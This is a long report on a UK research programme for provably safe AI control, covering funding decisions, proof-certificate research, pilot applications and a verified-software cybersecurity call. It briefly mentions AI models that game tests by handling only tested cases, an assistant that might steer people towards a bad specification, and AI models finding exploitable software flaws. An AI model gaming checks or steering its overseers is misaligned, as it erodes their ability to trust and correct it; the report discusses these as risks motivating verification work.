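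Ammann suggests that for subjects such as ecology and macroeconomics, where causes are uncertain, a checker may have to show that a model is consistent rather than correct. A faster drafting assistant would not remove that limit.

The coherent-reasoning objective has largely moved from the AI model to the software around it. A coding agent can now write the storm example as a small program and have conventional software compute the 14%. The program makes the answer consistent, even if the language model would have guessed badly. Ammann's plan for the programme's tooling adds a database that can refuse a new entry unless the AI system supplies a proof that the entry fits with the rest. This is probably a better solution than training a network to be coherent, at least for mathematical models that conventional software can handle. For very large mathematical models, somebody still has to develop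 the fast approximations that Dalrymple asked for.

There is little sign that certified control arrived by default. AI companies earn their money from assistants and coding agents and have much less commercial reason to train a battery controller with a proven limit on its failures. The methods in Ammann's reading list come from specialists. In 2023, for example, Đorđe Žikelić and colleagues published a method for training controllers for systems with random behaviour and giving them formal guarantees. A general-purpose agent could now write much of the code for such a method, which reduces the work, but a team still has to choose the system, obtain a credible model of it and test the result. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann treats certified control as something to move into once the tools have matured.

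The forecast was therefore most accurate in mathematics and code, where AI companies had their own reasons to make progress. Dalrymple had hoped that the programme's open-source tools would give them more reason to do so. He explained to ARIA that a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to handle only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. Rewarding proofs could make frontier models better at verification, which would make the tools more useful once those models were released. It would do little for a controller that has no specification, because a proof needs one.

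Using general models also makes the programme dependent on systems it doesn't control. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker protects against false proofs but not against an assistant that steers people towards a bad specification.

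### Where the £18 million went

ARIA moved the £18 million into tooling. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that tooling was fully funded, so ARIA had presumably committed the money within about six months of announcing the cancellation.

The funding is hard to trace to individual teams. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2026) lists large increases to existing agreements between April and June 2026 but does not name the programmes they belong to. Five of the increases went to organisations that already worked on Safeguarded AI or related research.

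| Recipient | Increase | Value before the increase |
|---|---|---|
| HASH | £5.69m | £0.82m |
| Galois | £3.21m | £0.18m |
| Ink & Switch | £1.71m | £3.20m |
| Topos Research | £0.85m | £1.07m |
| Topos Institute | £0.38m | £0.62m |

Together they total about £11.8 million, including VAT. Before its increase, Ink & Switch's agreement had the same value, to the pound, as a Safeguarded AI contract that ARIA signed in July 2025, so that increase almost certainly belongs to the programme. The Galois increase extended a small award from the wider "Mathematics for Safe AI" opportunity space.

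The largest of the five increases, HASH's, may not be for tooling. HASH signed a £3.04 million Safeguarded AI contract in July 2025, but the increase was to a different agreement, worth £0.82 million. That agreement is closer in size to an application pilot, and ARIA had said early in 2026 that it might extend a few pilots that had made exceptional progress.

The published totals are also hard to reconcile. ARIA had planned to spend about £24 million on tooling. With the £18 million and another £5.4 million for the application pilots, that comes to about £47 million, which leaves less than £12 million of the programme's £59 million. Yet ARIA is putting £22 million into cybersecurity projects. Underspending on earlier calls could explain part of the difference but probably not all of it. ARIA may have added money from elsewhere, or some of the £18 million may have gone to cybersecurity after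 all.

### What stopping saved and what it lost

ARIA budgeted £1 million for Phase 1, and the two awards in its register suggest that it spent well under that. Phase 1 gave it several months to watch AI progress before committing £18 million. It had not signed a contract with a winner, so it had no institute to close or staff to dismiss. If it had gone ahead, it would have spent much of 2026 paying a new organisation to work on proof search while much richer companies overtook it. For the proof-search part of the plan, cancelling was a good decision, and few public funders would have made it so fast.

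The process deserves less credit than the result. ARIA had designed its checkpoint to test whether a team was good enough, and nothing in the timetable required anyone to ask whether the work was still worth doing. That question came up only because Dalrymple happened to mention his doubts to a colleague. He estimated that he would probably have rejected every team anyway, so Rowstron's question may mostly have saved time.

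The forecasting error cost some applicants money. Dalrymple opened the £18 million call in June 2025, three months after METR had reported that progress might be speeding up, and by October he thought the award was probably not worth making. Phase 1 winners had a grant to cover their work. Teams that applied without one paid for their own, and those that had prepared more thoroughly lost more.

Part of the original design lost its purpose along with the award. A secure non-profit could have controlled who used these methods only if nobody else had them. Once anyone can rent models with similar abilities, even a careful board in London can't keep those abilities from criminals. The organisation was also supposed to maintain the open-source tools after 2027. That work was still needed, and in May 2026 Ammann was still trying to work out who would do it.

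The most serious loss is certified control, which resulted from the award's design as well as its cancellation. Dalrymple had put all four objectives into a single award because he thought they depended on one another, so when proof search no longer needed public money, policy training lost its funding too. By then there was less reason to keep them together, because a small team could have used general models to draft world models and find proofs, and concentrated on training controllers. ARIA could have tried this without betting against the AI companies. A quarter of the award, £4.5 million, would have paid nine people for two years at the same £250,000 a year each.

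## What the mathematical and software work has produced

The £18 million from the cancelled award made tooling by far the largest part of the programme. Its mathematicians have published useful results on finding and combining proofs of safety. The common language Dalrymple wanted them to write together has been slower to appear.

### The common language

The theorists were to define their languages in one shared document, specifying each one's syntax (how people and software write and store an expression) and semantics (what the expression means mathematically). If the semantics are vague, one team may use "failure rate" to mean failures per hour while another uses it to mean failures per simulated step, and a proof that combines the two would be invalid.

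In the 2026 thesis, Ammann calls the document a "reference definition" and wants it to come with a library of results about combining models. She also wants the languages to cover systems whose state can't be described by a finite list of numbers, such as the temperature at every point along a power cable. She keeps only the restriction that the set of possible states must be σ-compact, which roughly means that it can be covered by a sequence of bounded, well-behaved pieces.

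Under Dalrymple's timetable, the theorists were due to hand the definition to the software developers in September 2026. Late that month, ARIA's *Funded projects* still described the document as an "intended output". ARIA may not have updated the wording, but no announcement of a finished definition seems to have followed. Any delay leaves the developers less time to implement the language before the programme ends.

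ARIA lists 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. It gives no reasons, and the label "closed" doesn't distinguish a project that finished from one that stopped early. The closed projects are:

- Ohad Kammar's at Edinburgh, on the "core representation" underlying safeguarded AI
- Fabio Zanasi's at University College London (UCL), on diagrams for random processes
- Vanessa Kosoy's at the non-profit ALTER, on learning theory
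- Nobuko Yoshida's at Oxford, on protocols for distributed processes
- Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs's in Glasgow, on programming with category theory
- Alexandra Silva's at UCL and Cornell, on randomised distributed systems
- Stefano Gogioso's at the company Hashberg, on faster verification of neural networks

### Neural networks as proofs about hardware

The best measured result comes from chip design. Bugs in a chip can't be fixed after it is manufactured, and the median custom chip design project spends 60% of its time on verification. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to serve as proof certificates for hardware designs.

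One of their examples is a circuit that fills a buffer with data packets until it holds seven, empties it, and starts again. The engineers want a proof that the buffer will always fill up again. They write this property in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about a system's behaviour over time.

The certificate is a countdown in which a network assigns a number to each state of the circuit. The number is 14 just after the buffer has been full and falls by one at every step until the buffer is full again. Because the number has a lower limit, it can't keep falling for ever, so the buffer must eventually fill again. A similar countdown shows that the buffer also keeps becoming empty.

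The team finds the countdown by simulating random runs of the circuit and training the network until its output falls wherever it should in the recorded steps. A conventional solver then searches every possible step of the circuit for one that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the team adds that step to the training data and tries again. If none exists, the proof is complete. Before this check, the team converts the network to whole-number arithmetic, so the proof covers the exact network it uses and avoids the rounding errors that Hatfield-Dodds had complained about in other verification tools.

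The team tried the method on 194 tasks, with a limit of five hours for each.

| Tool | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Neural model checking | 180 |
| Leading commercial tool (unnamed) | 156 |
| nuXmv (academic) | 117 |
| ABC (academic) | 57 |

These are good results for a prototype whose networks have only 13 neurons in their hidden layers. But all 194 tasks are variants of ten designs, and the lead over the commercial tool comes from three of them: a seven-segment display, a delay circuit and a Gray-code counter. The commercial tool did better on three other designs and tied on the remaining four. On a video controller, it solved all ten variants, while the neural method solved none because training got stuck. Giacobbe and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to other designs.

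The paper credits Safeguarded AI with part of the funding. The programme can't have paid for much of the work, since the paper appeared only about three months after ARIA had promised applicants an answer. Two of the four researchers were at Amazon Web Services, and the team has published its code on GitHub.

### Limits on long-run risk

Hardware of this kind either meets its specification or doesn't, but a power grid's safety has to be expressed as a probability because equipment fails at random. The toy certificate for the grid put an upper limit on the chance of ever reaching a dangerous state. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) extended this kind of proof to any requirement that linear temporal logic can express, such as "after any fault, the system eventually recovers". They too credit the programme with part of their funding.

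Their running example is a gambler, who might start with £10 and in each round win £1 with probability 0.51 or lose £1 with probability 0.49. He stops if he runs out of money. The exact chance that he ever goes broke is (49/51)^10, or about 67%. To prove a lower limit on it, they pick a higher sum, say £100, and use two functions of his current money x:

- V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)^x) / (1 − (49/51)^100) limits the chance that he ever reaches £100. Starting from £10, this is at most 34%.
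- V₁(x) = 100 − x falls by 0.02 per round on average, because he wins slightly more often than he loses. It can't keep falling for ever without dropping below zero, so he can't stay between £0 and £100 for ever.

He must therefore go broke or reach £100. He reaches £100 at most 34% of the time, so he goes broke at least 66% of the time. Replacing £100 with £200 raises this minimum to 67.02%, almost the exact answer.

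The same recipe works for any requirement whose truth doesn't change when steps are added to or removed from the beginning of a run. "The gambler reaches £100 at least once" isn't like that, since deleting the start of a run could delete the only time it happened. Abate and colleagues handle requirements like this one by adding a small memory that records whether the event has occurred. They also prove that choosing the right region, such as "below £200", can bring the limit as close to the true probability as anyone wants, but a computer still has to find that region and the functions that go with it.

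Their software searches for the functions automatically, mostly among polynomials. The table shows how allowing more complicated polynomials improved its limits on the chance of going broke when starting with £10, and on the chance of starting with £50 and reaching £100 before falling below £10.

| Highest power allowed | Going broke (exact answer 0.670) | Time | Reaching £100 first (exact answer 0.828) | Time |
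|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.380 to 0.671 | 9 s | 0.610 to 1.000 | 5 s |
| 3 | 0.545 to 0.671 | 10 s | 0.709 to 0.974 | 7 s |
| 4 | 0.601 to 0.671 | 24 s | 0.776 to 0.908 | 12 s |
| 5 | 0.621 to 0.671 | 88 s | 0.807 to 0.880 | 59 s |

The exact answers always lie within the limits. But a person can work out both answers by hand, and even the best lower limit on the chance of going broke is off by 0.05, which is 500 times the total risk of one in 10,000 allowed in Dalrymple's example. The upper limit on that chance is much tighter because the software searched for an exponential function, which suits the problem better. For a real grid, nobody knows in advance what kind of function will work.

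The software can also choose a controller's settings and prove a property of them at the same time. In one very small test of this certified control, it took 13 seconds to find a setting with at least a 95% chance of reaching £100 first.

ARIA's money extended work that was already under way. The same three researchers had published certificates for requirements that hold with probability 1 in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales* (2024), before ARIA had chosen its teams. A month after the three released their 2025 paper, *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) presented a certificate for the same problem and also described it as the first. No one in this second group leads one of ARIA's 22 theory projects. The field would probably have had such a certificate in 2025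 without the programme.

### Combining models and proofs

Proofs about a whole system quickly become impractical as it grows. A system of ten components, each with 100 possible states, has 100^10, or 10^20, possible combinations. If engineers can check each component separately, they have only 1,000 states to examine, plus the connections between the components. Several of the funded projects are developing ways to do this.

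The most practical work is ULTIMATE, a project that Radu Calinescu leads at the University of York and ARIA lists as active. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) describes its framework, which works out how models depend on one another, sends each to a suitable existing solver, and feeds the results into the models that need them. For example, a power grid's maintenance model may need the failure rate of transformers, which depends on a separate weather model. The framework handles both random events and choices without assigned probabilities.

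ULTIMATE can also estimate a model's unknown figures from data. That would help engineers avoid mistakes like the one in the toy grid model. But a user has to trust every solver the framework calls, unless each also produces a certificate that a small program can check.

Capucci and Myers, who both acknowledge ARIA grants, take a more abstract approach in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026). A Lyapunov function is a score used to show that a system settles down after a disturbance. The score keeps falling until the system is back in its normal state. In assume-guarantee reasoning, which dates from the 1980s, engineers prove that a component behaves well as long as its inputs do. They then check that each component's guarantee covers the assumptions made about the next one's inputs.

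Take two voltage regulators in a row. Let x be the first one's error, y the second one's, and a an outside disturbance. Each error dies away by itself, but a pushes x up and x pushes y up:

x′ = −x + a and y′ = −y + x

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes. With the scores U = x² and W = y²/2, a few lines of algebra give a certificate for each regulator:

U′ ≤ −U + a² and W′ ≤ −W + U/2

The second certificate assumes that U stays small, and the first guarantees that it will if a does. Adding them gives

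(U + W)′ ≤ −U/2 − W + a² ≤ −(U + W)/2 + a²

So the total score falls until it is small compared with the disturbance, and nobody had to analyse the two regulators as a single system. This works only if the scores fit together. With W = y² instead, the second certificate becomes W′ ≤ −W + U, the two U terms cancel, and the sum no longer shows that x decays. Whether the scores fit depends on a quantity that Capucci and Myers call the "slack", and they work out how it adds up when engineers connect many components.

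They also prove that a certificate for a simple model carries over to a more detailed one if the simple model faithfully simplifies it. An engineer could then prove something about a coarse model of a grid and apply the result to the full model.

Control theorists already knew that stable systems connected in a row stay stable, and Capucci and Myers use that fact as their worked example. They contribute a general algebra that covers such cases together with ordinary digital machines and random processes. They have not implemented it or measured whether it saves any work. Their general construction also did not fit Lyapunov functions, so they built a separate one for those functions.

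They want to extend the method to supermartingale certificates like those of Abate and colleagues, and they thank Giacobbe and Roy for discussions. This is a small sign that some of the theorists are learning to use each other's methods, as Dalrymple had hoped.

### What category theory is for

Capucci and Myers use category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through the arrows between them and how those arrows combine. Ammann is relying on it as the basis for the common language. Petri nets, electronic circuits and computer programs can all be treated as diagrams of objects and arrows, so a single theory of diagrams might cover them all.

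The programme's preferred tool is the double category, which has two kinds of arrow. In *Category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield (2025) gives the example of sets connected both by functions, which assign exactly one output to each element, and by relations, which can link any elements. In Myers's theory of systems, one kind of arrow connects components and the other compares a system with a simplified version of it. Engineers need both because they build large models out of small ones and replace detailed models with coarse ones. According to *Category Theorists in AI* (2025), Myers's project aims to help experts, other stakeholders and computers design a model that anyone can audit.

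In August 2025, about 50 category theorists and software engineers from the programme met in Bristol. The programme uses some of the mathematician John Baez's earlier work, but he had decided not to take part. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) suggested that category theory is attractive because software based on very general mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. Capucci commented that much of the toolkit combines existing methods and that "the innovative part is mostly in doing all of it at once."

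The mathematics is so general that its uses are also hard to control. Baez developed some of it to model epidemics, and that work then inspired the theory Myers is building for ARIA. Capucci agreed that category theorists work at too abstract a level to rule out harmful uses, and thought the best they could do was encourage good applications and be politically active.

So far, the funded work with the best measurements doesn't need category theory. The neural certificates for hardware use automata, a solver and ordinary machine learning, and the probability limits rest on results known for decades. Category theory is supposed to help most when people join many different models together, and no team has yet published a measured example of that. The existing results therefore don't fairly test the bet on category theory, but they leave the case for the common language resting mainly on argument.

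### CatColab and the planned platform

CatColab, which people use to build models together as diagrams, is the most visible software connected with the programme. It comes from the Topos Institute. ARIA largely funds the institute's UK branch, and Longterm Wiki, a website that lists grants, includes one from ARIA for CatColab itself. In *ACT for Public Health*, Baez (2025) names Evan Patterson and Kevin Carlson among CatColab's pioneers.

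The diagrams it can handle include causal loop diagrams, in which each arrow has a plus or minus sign. For example, more infections make people more cautious (plus), and more caution leads to fewer infections (minus). Multiplying the signs around the loop gives a minus, so the loop tends to limit an outbreak. The diagram doesn't show how large or fast the effects are, so it lacks much of what a world model would need to support a proof of safety.

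Topos demonstrated CatColab at the Bristol meeting, and Baez discussed it with mathematicians interested in public health. There is little public evidence yet that grid operators or hospitals use it.

The larger platform that Ammann describes in the 2026 thesis would store models and proofs as structured objects instead of text files. An AI agent could then retrieve every theorem that depends on a certain battery's capacity without reading thousands of pages. The platform would reject any change that lacked a required proof. Each agent would work on its own copy and merge its changes later, so that many agents could try different proofs at once.

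These features can work against each other. Suppose a model limits the total output of a site's batteries to 10 megawatts, and two agents each add a 6-megawatt battery to their own copies. Each change is valid separately, but together the batteries come to 12 megawatts. Ordinary version control might merge the changes without a warning if they are in different parts of a file. Ammann wants the platform to report exactly which constraint the merge would break. That is much more useful, but somebody then has to decide which battery to remove. Working separately saves agents less time the more often their changes conflict.

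The platform also has to check many kinds of proof. The formats Dalrymple listed in the February 2025 call include certificates from general-purpose solvers, neural barrier certificates and any new proof systems the theorists might develop. A fault in any one of the checkers could let a false theorem into the database, where other proofs might rely on it. So the platform will be harder to trust than a single proof checker of a few hundred lines.

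Dalrymple told ARIA that, after the cancellation, he widened the toolkit's purpose beyond controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware, auditing groups of AI agents and handling more informal knowledge. But in May 2026, almost a year after the developers were due to start, Ammann was still describing the platform by listing its aims.

### Would Lean do the same job?

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking proofs. It is general enough to define Markov processes, differential equations and category theory, so engineers could in principle write their world models and specifications in it today. It also has a small trusted core, and AI systems are good at using it, as the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture showed. A new language would start with no record of successful use by AI systems and far fewer examples for them to learn from.

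Ammann says existing proof software was designed for people, who write slowly and work in small groups. She expects AI agents to produce proofs several orders of magnitude larger than any so far, and thinks text files and one-at-a-time checking will hold the agents back. But she wants to keep some of the best ideas from proof assistants, including the small trusted core.

The AI proofs of 2026 weaken this argument by showing that software designed for people can handle very difficult proofs written by machines. They don't refute it, because they concern famous theorems, which stay fixed. Engineers would revise a model of a power grid every week, and each change could affect hundreds of earlier proofs. ARIA could settle much of the question by having the same AI model verify the same changing system in Lean and on the new platform, then comparing the time taken and the errors.

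The programme doesn't have to choose one or the other. Dalrymple's call asked for the platform to work with Lean, and anyone could write Capucci and Myers's rules in Lean and use them there. The theory could therefore be worth the money even if nobody adopts the platform. That makes the mathematics a safer investment than the software, which will be valuable only if it becomes clearly better than tools AI companies already use.

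### How much risk to accept

A safety specification needs a numerical limit, which neither Lean nor category theory can supply. The six sociotechnical teams are responsible for the question of how to set it. One grant went to the University of Warwick for a project on aggregating safety preferences, and another to the Meaning Alignment Institute for work on better formal models of society, according to Longterm Wiki. The teams seem to have published little so far that an engineer could use to choose a limit.

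The choice of rule can matter as much as the mathematics. Suppose a grid operator would accept a yearly blackout risk of one in 1,000, the regulator one in 10,000 and local households one in 100,000. Averaging the three figures gives a limit of about one in 2,700, the median is one in 10,000, and letting anyone veto sets the limit at one in 100,000. A controller with a proven risk of one in 5,000 would pass under the average but fail under the other two rules.

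In May 2026, more than a year after ARIA chose the teams, Ammann still listed this as an open problem. She also wanted ways for people to bargain over risks without fully knowing each other's preferences. A regulator may also need to check a proof about a system whose details the company wants to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, might help, but Ammann writes that adapting them to systems of this size needs more research. Until then, application teams have to agree on limits with their own customers.

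## Applications: from power grids and clinical trials to cybersecurity

Dalrymple looked for those customers in industries that had good reasons to distrust AI. In the August 2024 call, Dalrymple listed the conditions that a suitable application area should meet:

- Experts already understand the problem, and it is hard only because it has many moving parts or needs a lot of computing.
- Small errors in the starting data don't swamp the prediction.
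- Operators hold back from automation because AI is too unreliable for work where failures are costly.
- The problem has small and large versions, so a team can start with an easy one.
- Operators already have some method, however rough or expensive, to compare a new one with.
- The data contain no systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds in total.

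In the 2026 thesis, Ammann puts the last condition at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, which comes to a similar sum over a decade.

A power grid meets these conditions well. Engineers have understood electric circuits for more than a century, and a team can start with one street and work up to a country. Dalrymple's 20 candidate areas also included railway signalling, radio networks that use less energy, and clinical trials. In a trial, an AI system might decide how many of the next patients should get each dose, under a specification that limits the risk of serious side effects. He evidently didn't apply the conditions strictly, since the list also included weather forecasting, the textbook example of a system in which small errors grow quickly.

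### The pilot projects

ARIA chose nine teams for the first phase, with a budget of £5.4 million, or about £600,000 per team. The teams had to study customers' needs, write test problems and design tests that anyone could later use to judge a controller, but they did not have to build one. Dalrymple also invited operators who would only supply information and answer the developers' questions.

One of the pilots, SAGEflex, aims to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries that Great Britain will add to its electricity grid on the way to net zero (University of Oxford, 2025). If a million cars start charging at 7 kilowatts each when the price drops at midnight, demand jumps by 7 gigawatts, more than twice the planned output of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station. A controller could stagger the charging, but its world model would have to allow for owners who unplug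 early or ignore the schedule.

Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of HASH lead another pilot, SAILS, which deals with the supply of medicines. HASH had experience with agent-based simulation, in which a program models each firm or person separately. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, then built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes and picked out the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. HASH has extended the work to chemicals and manufacturing.

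An example shows why a team might need so many interviews. Suppose a hospital buys a drug from two suppliers, and each fails to deliver in one month out of 100. If the failures are independent, both suppliers fail together in one month out of 10,000. But suppose both buy an ingredient from the same factory, and its closures cause half of each supplier's failures. They then fail together about once in 200 months, 50 times as often. Either supplier's delivery records, taken alone, would look the same in both cases. A proof based on a model that omits the factory would be valid but useless, and a purchasing manager might mention the factory in an interview.

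ARIA writes that the SAILS team is working with industrial partners on products that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. ARIA gives no figures for savings or late deliveries and no proven limit on the risk of a shortage, but the first phase did not require these. That phase could show that customers were interested and that the problem was suitable. Showing that guaranteed AI adds value beyond ordinary AI required a working product, which ARIA had left to the second phase.

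### Why ARIA cancelled the second phase

For the second phase, ARIA had planned to split £8.4 million among two to four teams, which would work full-time, first on a proof of concept and then on a product that an operator could deploy. It dropped the plan in early 2026, but the nine pilots continued to their scheduled end. That spring, ARIA added £5.69 million to one of HASH's agreements. If this was an extension of SAILS, that pilot received about two-thirds of the budget planned for the whole second phase.

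ARIA said it chose cybersecurity because the need there was the most acute and urgent. Dalrymple had given a second reason in his November 2025 interview with ARIA: feedback is much faster in information technology than in physical systems.

He was right about how quickly feedback arrives. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof within minutes, and an attacker can test a program the same week. Physical trials are slow because the failures that matter are rare. Suppose an operator will accept one blackout in ten years. A controller that causes one every two years, five times the accepted rate, would still get through a one-year trial without a blackout about 61% of the time.

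The cybersecurity work was also urgent. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated as high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The method was fairly simple, as Ammann describes it in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. A short script prompted the model to read each file, find something exploitable and check that the exploit worked, and an expert occasionally steered it.

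Defenders can use the same models to find and fix bugs, and Ammann thinks they should. But she points out that a defender also has to install each fix, often on old equipment that can't be switched off, and an attacker can exploit the bug until then. Each fix also removes only one bug. She therefore wants software that has no such bugs to begin with.

Another reason for delay, which ARIA did not list, was that the programme's own tools weren't ready. Second-phase teams were supposed to build on the machine-learning work, which ARIA had cancelled, and on an unfinished platform. General-purpose models could have filled some of the gap. The missing tools were a reason to postpone the second phase, but they don't explain why ARIA cancelled it.

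### Software that attackers could not break

The best precedent is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which parts of a computer's memory and which devices each program can use. An ordinary kernel can have millions of lines of code, and a bug in it may give an attacker control of the whole machine. seL4 is a microkernel, which does only the most essential jobs and leaves the rest to separate programs. It has about 9,300 lines, and in 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. If an attacker takes over the program that runs a drone's camera, seL4 still prevents that program from reaching the flight controls, as long as the engineers set the permissions correctly.

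DARPA's HACMS programme, which ran from 2012 to 2017, tested this kind of software on real vehicles. Expert attackers failed to break software that included seL4, even on a manned helicopter.

Dalrymple's objection to red-teaming AI models, that a better attacker might have succeeded, also applies to a failed attack here. But the failure means more when the software also has a proof. The proof rules out every violation of the specification, including ones nobody thought of, and the attackers can look for mistakes in the specification and for hardware that doesn't behave as the proof assumes. HACMS is therefore strong evidence that verified software can resist attack, although the evidence comes from a small number of vehicles with carefully chosen software.

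The cost kept the method from spreading. ARIA's cybersecurity call puts the work on seL4 at about 27 person-years. That is roughly 344 lines per person per year, or a line and a half per working day. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take 2,900 person-years, and probably more, because proof effort has historically scaled badly with size. Another landmark, the verified compiler CompCert, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. (A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, and a faulty one can introduce bugs into correct code.)

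### How far AI had reduced the work

By 2026, AI could do much of the labour that had made these projects slow. In a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, off-the-shelf models had to write code and prove that it met each specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. Dafny leaves much of the proof to an automated solver, which probably explains part of the difference. Most of the tasks were far smaller than a kernel, but the models were much weaker than those available a year later.

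The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, ran a more realistic test in early 2026. It used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, and to prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. The AI had no special training in theorem proving.

The theorem matters to anyone who stores files, but it covers only files that the compressor produced. An attacker would build a malicious file by hand, perhaps one that expands until it fills the computer's memory. The theorem would also hold for a program that returned every file unchanged. A security team would need further theorems, which someone would first have to think of.

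Neither result includes a labour figure to compare with seL4's 27 person-years, but ARIA's plans for its own projects suggest how much labour it hopes to save. It expects a typical team of two to four people to spend six weeks at a time building and verifying something. At seL4's pace, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. ARIA wants production-grade components, so the teams will have to work many times faster.

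### The 2026 call

ARIA opened the £20 million call on 20 May 2026. It sought three to six "blue teams", each receiving about £2.5 million to £3.5 million, to build security software and prove its most important properties. A "red team", receiving £2 million to £3 million, would attack everything the blue teams built, and no organisation could do both jobs.

Each sprint lasts eight weeks. For the first six, the blue team builds and verifies while the red team watches and prepares. The red team then has one week to break the system and write up what it tried. In the last week, the blue team studies the report and agrees a new target with ARIA. Dalrymple's original timetable had fixed deliveries up to two years ahead, and the £18 million award had shown how quickly such plans could go out of date. ARIA can now raise or lower its ambitions every two months.

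The money is also spent differently than it was on seL4, where people did nearly all the work. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per sprint on computing. There is time for about seven sprints between September 2026 and the end of November 2027, so computing could cost £1.4 million, or roughly half of an average award.

ARIA listed four kinds of target:

- components that operators can add to existing power, water or other critical systems without redesigning them
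- widely used software such as browsers, compilers and operating systems
- the computers and software that run AI models, where an attacker might steal a model or read other customers' data
- proof checkers themselves, since AI systems searching for proofs will also find any flaw that lets a false one through

Dalrymple's favourite candidate had been a verified firewall. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, and a firewall could protect those connections without requiring new equipment at either end.

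Teams keep ownership of the software they build but must publish their specifications and proofs, so that outsiders can inspect the security claims. If a team does nothing to bring its software into use within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require an open licence. This condition is sensible because industry didn't widely adopt verified software even after HACMS had shown that it works.

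ARIA estimates that stopping all purely technical cyberattacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide. It took an estimate of the total cost of cybercrime in 2020, noted how fast the figure was rising, and counted only the purely technical share. The valuation assumes that attackers who can no longer break the software will give up, but many would presumably switch to deceiving people.

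By autumn 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. ARIA says they range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If they all started on 1 September, the red team's first attacks took place in October, but ARIA describes only what the projects could achieve if they succeed. The red team may be stretched, because ARIA had told applicants for that role to expect three to five blue teams at a time.

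More teams can still join. ARIA first planned to consider late applications about once a month but now reviews them quarterly and, according to its funding page, may make no awards in a given round. Innovate UK Business Connect lists 31 October as the deadline for the autumn round and 30 November as the date for telling applicants the outcome. A team funded in that round would have about 11 months before the projects end.

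### What a security proof covers

One of ARIA's example targets involves WireGuard, a program that makes encrypted connections between devices. Organisations that use it need another program, called a control plane, to decide which devices may connect and to distribute the keys. For example, a water company might use one to let its engineers' laptops reach its pumping stations.

Let A be the set of permitted pairs of laptops and stations, and let K(s) be the set of laptops whose keys station s accepts. The company wants this statement to be true at all times:

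if laptop l is in K(s), then the pair (l, s) is in A

At the start, no station accepts any key, so the statement is true. The team then proves that no operation can make it false, such as enrolling a laptop, approving it, replacing its key, changing the company's policy or revoking access. The statement therefore stays true after any sequence of operations. A few proofs cover an unlimited number of possible sequences, which testing could not do.

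Revoking access is the hard case. When a thief steals a laptop, the control plane removes the laptop's pairs from A. A station that is offline then doesn't receive the new settings and keeps accepting the stolen key, so the statement is false. The team could make every key expire after an hour unless the control plane renews it. The team could then prove a weaker statement, that no station accepts a key more than an hour after the company revokes it. But a station that loses contact for an hour would also lock out the engineer trying to repair it remotely.

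The new proof depends on the station's clock being right. In ARIA's example, the team can also assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that whoever issues identities does so correctly. If the company enrols an impostor's laptop by mistake, the impostor will get in even though every theorem still holds.

### Whether cybersecurity tests the original claim

In 2024, Dalrymple, the programme's first director, deliberately left verified software out of the applications call. He considered it very suitable for a simplified gatekeeper, because the specification already contains all the world model that is needed. But he thought the AI community "already perceived [it] to be possible and valuable", so a success would change few minds. In its 2026 call, ARIA put £20 million into this field.

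The change can be defended. Researchers in 2024 accepted that a large team could verify a small kernel over several years, but few would have expected four people to verify a new piece of production software every two months. If the teams manage that, they will change people's views of what is possible, though on a different question from the one in the original thesis.

| Part of the original proposal | Do the cybersecurity projects test it? |
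|---|---|
| AI finds a proof and a small program checks it | Yes, on much larger software than before |
| People and AI write the specification together | Yes, though mostly for properties of code |
| The world model matches the physical world | Only where the proof depends on hardware |
| A proof limits the probability of harm | Rarely, since most security properties simply hold or fail |
| A monitor and a backup controller guard against a bad model | Hardly at all |
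| Operators adopt the result | Yes, for software |

ARIA wants cybersecurity teams to extend their proofs from source code down to the processor, which requires a mathematical model of the processor. Manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of ordinary prose, and two companies can read the same passage differently. Modelling how several processor cores share memory is still a research problem. So a security team can prove something about a model that doesn't match the real processor.

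Still, a processor is the easiest kind of system to model, because people designed it to follow rules and a team can check its model against billions of instructions in an afternoon. It is harder to model the habits of electric-car owners, which nobody designed, or disruptions in the supply of a medicine, which may happen once in ten years and so provide little data for checking a model.

Failure in the cybersecurity projects would therefore be stronger evidence about the original claim than success. If AI can't cheaply verify software that has a clear specification, it is unlikely to do so for a power grid. But it could succeed with software and still fail with the grid. Suppose someone gives the original claim a 30% chance, and expects the cybersecurity projects to succeed with probability 95% if it is true and 70% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, success would raise their confidence only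 to 37%, while failure would cut it to 7%.

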